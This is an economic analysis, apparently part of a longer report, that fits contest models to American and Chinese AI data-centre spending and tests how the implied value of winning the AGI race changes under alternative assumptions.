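Data on who wins are unlikely to show which contest function is right. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review attempts to compare the ratio, logit and closely related probit forms in *Contest Functions*, and conclude that the three are "practically indistinguishable" in data. Even a full season of baseball games showed very little difference between the logit and the probit. AI has no such record of wins and losses, and researchers also have to substitute money for effort, which they can't observe directly.

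We can't always interpolate between contest functions either. *A Nested Contest* mixes a Tullock contest with an all-pay auction and finds that total effort in the mixture doesn't always fall between the totals for the two.

### How much of the spending is a race

If $100 billion of each country's capex is ordinary investment unrelated to the race, American race spending is $700 billion and Chinese race spending is $39 billion, a ratio of 18. Subtracting the $100 billion removes an eighth of American capex but nearly three quarters of Chinese capex.

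The American prize more than doubles, to $14 trillion, even though American race spending is lower than before. Against a rival that spends only $39 billion, the prize would have to be enormous for the United States to find its 700th billion dollars of spending worthwhile. If dates alone explained a ratio of 18, the two countries' dates would have to differ by 29 years, even if each country were certain of its own.

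This calculation assumes that ordinary data centres don't help anyone win the race. If a company can use the same chips to serve customers today and train a frontier model next month, the ordinary $100 billion counts towards its country's effort. Each side's last dollar then has the same effect on its chance of winning as in the original fit, so the implied prizes return to $6.3 trillion and $1.1 trillion. The two table rows where the countries recover different shares of their capex make the same assumption about the recovered part.

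The right answer is probably in between, and may differ by country. China's ordinary data centres may add less to a race for AGI, because Tencent takes longer to train models on Chinese chips.

### What the loser keeps

The original fit assumes that the winner gets all of AGI's value. If the winner instead gets three quarters and the loser gets one quarter, the gap between winning and losing is only half of the total value. This gap is the prize in the race model's sense. In the model by Fan and colleagues, effort is proportional to this kind of gap, so the same spending implies the same prize but twice the total value, or $12.7 trillion for the United States and $2.2 trillion for China.

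The ratio of the total values changes only if the two countries expect different splits between winner and loser. If the United States thinks the loser gets nothing and China thinks the loser keeps 41%, both could value AGI at $6.3 trillion, expect it on the same date, and still spend $800 billion and $139 billion respectively. Disagreement about how easily a loser can catch up could therefore explain the whole gap in spending.

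### Firms or states as the players

American companies may be racing mainly against each other. Suppose five equal firms each spend $160 billion of the $800 billion, and none of them cares about China. Under Corchón's formula with m = 1, each of n equal players spends (n − 1)/n² of its prize. For five players that is 4/25, so a prize of $1 trillion per firm would explain all of the American spending without any race against China.

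Now add China as a sixth player. Each player's prize is the square of everyone's total spending divided by what all its rivals spend:

each American firm's prize = 939² / 779 = $1,132 billion.

The Chinese prize is still $1,102 billion, as in the original fit, so each American firm now has about the same prize as China. If we also split China into four equal companies, each spends about $35 billion and has a prize of $975 billion. Each Chinese company's prize is 14% smaller than an American firm's, but it spends 78% less, because a player with a slightly smaller prize has little reason to take part in a crowded contest.

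Cornes and Hartley prove that enough strong players can make weaker ones drop out. In the version with China as one player, China would stop spending if its prize fell below $906 billion, 18% less than the fitted figure. The five American firms would then spend $906 billion between them instead of $800 billion, because each would have a better chance of winning. In the two-country model, however, a smaller Chinese prize makes American spending fall.

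This version assumes that Microsoft minds losing to Google exactly as much as losing to Alibaba. At the other extreme, American firms might care only that some American firm wins, and each would then prefer to let the others pay (free riding). Corchón shows that if costs are linear, a group's total effort in this situation does not depend on how many members it has, so each of the five firms would have to value an American victory at $6.3 trillion to explain the spending. No company could expect to gain that much from a rival's success, so commercial rivalry explains corporate capex much better than a shared wish to beat China.

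A government could care about a national victory and change what its companies do through subsidies or export controls. A better model would have both firms and states as players, each with its own prize. We would then need to know how much of the capex responds to each prize, which we can't infer from the totals.

Adding players can also speed up the race. In Gan's model, going from two equal labs to three raises the share of computing power each puts into research from 11% to 50%. These results may not extend to more decisive contests. According to *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), little is known about whether an equilibrium exists when many unequal players compete and returns to effort are increasing.

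### Mistaken beliefs about the rival

The original fit assumes that each country correctly predicts what the other will spend. If the Americans instead expect China to spend e billion dollars, their $800 billion implies a prize of

(800 + e)² / e.

The lowest possible value of the American prize is $3.2 trillion, which occurs when the Americans expect China to spend $800 billion (e = 800). They would expect this if they thought China valued the prize as highly as they do. So if American executives believe the warnings about a Chinese race to AGI, their prize may be only half the original estimate. If they then learned how much China actually values the prize and both countries adjusted, American spending would fall to about $610 billion and Chinese spending would rise to about $210 billion.

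China could make the opposite mistake by assuming that the Americans want the prize no more than it does. It would then expect them to spend only $139 billion, and its own spending of $139 billion would imply a prize of $0.56 trillion, again half the original figure. If both sides are mistaken, both prizes halve and the ratio of the American prize to the Chinese one stays at 5.8. The ratio falls to 2.9 if only the Americans are mistaken and rises to 11.4 if only the Chinese are.

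A side can also misjudge how well it turns money into progress. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models players who overestimate the effect of their own effort, which is mathematically the same as underestimating the effect of their rivals' effort. The players know each other's views, and each thinks the others are wrong. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that overconfident people usually judge the prize's value well but exaggerate their chance of winning it. If so, the original fit may attribute the effects of confidence to a large prize, or the reverse.

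If the Americans think that each of their dollars does as much as two Chinese dollars, when in fact the dollars are equally effective, the implied American prize rises from $6.3 trillion to $10.9 trillion. Someone who already feels sure of winning sees little point in spending more, so it takes a larger prize to explain their spending.

With five American firms and no China, the effect is the opposite. If each firm thinks its own dollars count double, the implied prize falls from $1 trillion to $0.72 trillion. Each firm starts with only a one in five chance of winning, so believing that its dollars are more effective makes it more eager to spend. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove more generally that, among equal players, overconfidence lowers effort when there are few players, but moderate overconfidence raises it when there are many.

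The result also depends on how we model overconfidence. Bansah, Neilson and Lee (2024) treat it as a direct overestimate of the chance of winning. In their two-player contest, an overconfident player puts in more effort than an unbiased rival.

Research reviewed by Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also finds that people tend to spend more in laboratory contests than the equilibrium predicts. If the United States and China both spend twice as much as the model predicts, the fitted prizes will be twice their true size, although the ratio between them will still be right.

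### Changing several assumptions at once

Changing one assumption at a time can be misleading because assumptions interact. Lowering decisiveness to 0.5 raises the American prize from $6.3 trillion to $7.7 trillion. Setting aside $100 billion of ordinary investment on each side instead raises it to $14 trillion. The two changes together raise it to only $9.1 trillion. Once the race is very uneven, lower decisiveness mainly makes it more even, which reduces the prize needed to explain American spending.

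One-at-a-time tests also leave most combinations of assumptions unexamined. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) represents three assumptions as the dimensions of a cube, with the original values at its centre. Changing one assumption can reach the middle of a face but never a corner, where all three are extreme. The problem gets worse with more assumptions. With ten, such tests cover at most 0.25% of the possible combinations, according to *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025).

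Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed over 100 articles on the value of keeping investment options open and found that most relied too heavily on tests that change one input at a time. They recommend varying all the inputs together in a large random sample and measuring how much each contributes to the variation in the results. To do this for the AI race, we would need a probability distribution for each input, and we have no good basis for choosing one for inputs such as the share of race spending.

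We can still calculate how much the results could vary. Both ranges below assume a Tullock contest between two countries, with no spending limit, correct beliefs about the rival, and decisiveness between 0.5 and 1. The narrow range uses capex ratios from 4.7 to 7.5 and counts between half and all of capex as race spending, with the same share in both countries. The wide range uses Rhodium's capex figures, but the share of capex recovered can vary from zero to three quarters independently in each country, and the race can take one to five years of spending.

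| Illustration | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| American prize | $2.8–7.7 trillion | $0.8–79 trillion |
| Chinese prize | $0.45–1.6 trillion | $0.3–5.3 trillion |
| Ratio of the prizes | 4.7–7.5 | 1.4–23 |
| China's chance of winning | 12–31% | 4–45% |

The ends of the wide range are unlikely, because each requires several extreme assumptions to hold at once. Even so, the American prize varies about a hundredfold with the same type of contest and the same players. The ratio between the two countries' prizes varies much less, because the length of the race and the shared part of the recovery share affect both prizes equally.

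### What survives and what reverses

In every version, China is more likely to lose than to win. This follows from its lower spending, as long as a dollar buys both sides the same amount of effort. For an even chance in the Tullock contest, China would have to get 5.8 times as much effort from each dollar as the United States does.

In every version, too, a larger American prize never leads China to spend more if China's own prize stays the same.

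The conclusion that the United States values winning more than China does is much less secure. It holds in the wide range, but it can fail if China spent as much as it could, and the difference nearly disappears if American firms compete separately. Even if the United States does value winning more, the two countries could agree about the total value of AGI and disagree only about what the loser keeps.

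The difference-form contest can reverse the conclusion that dates alone don't explain the spending gap. If both countries are certain of the middle-case dates, 2031 and 2040, the nine years between them are just enough to explain it. With constant hazard rates, the dates still aren't enough by themselves, but together with the larger American economy they explain slightly more than the whole gap.

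The most important reversal is that American optimism about AI affects American spending far more than Beijing's beliefs do if the main contest is between American firms. In the two-country Tullock contest, raising the American prize by half increases American spending by only 11%. With five American firms and China as the sixth player, raising each American firm's prize by half drives China out of the contest and increases American spending by 70%, to about $1.36 trillion.
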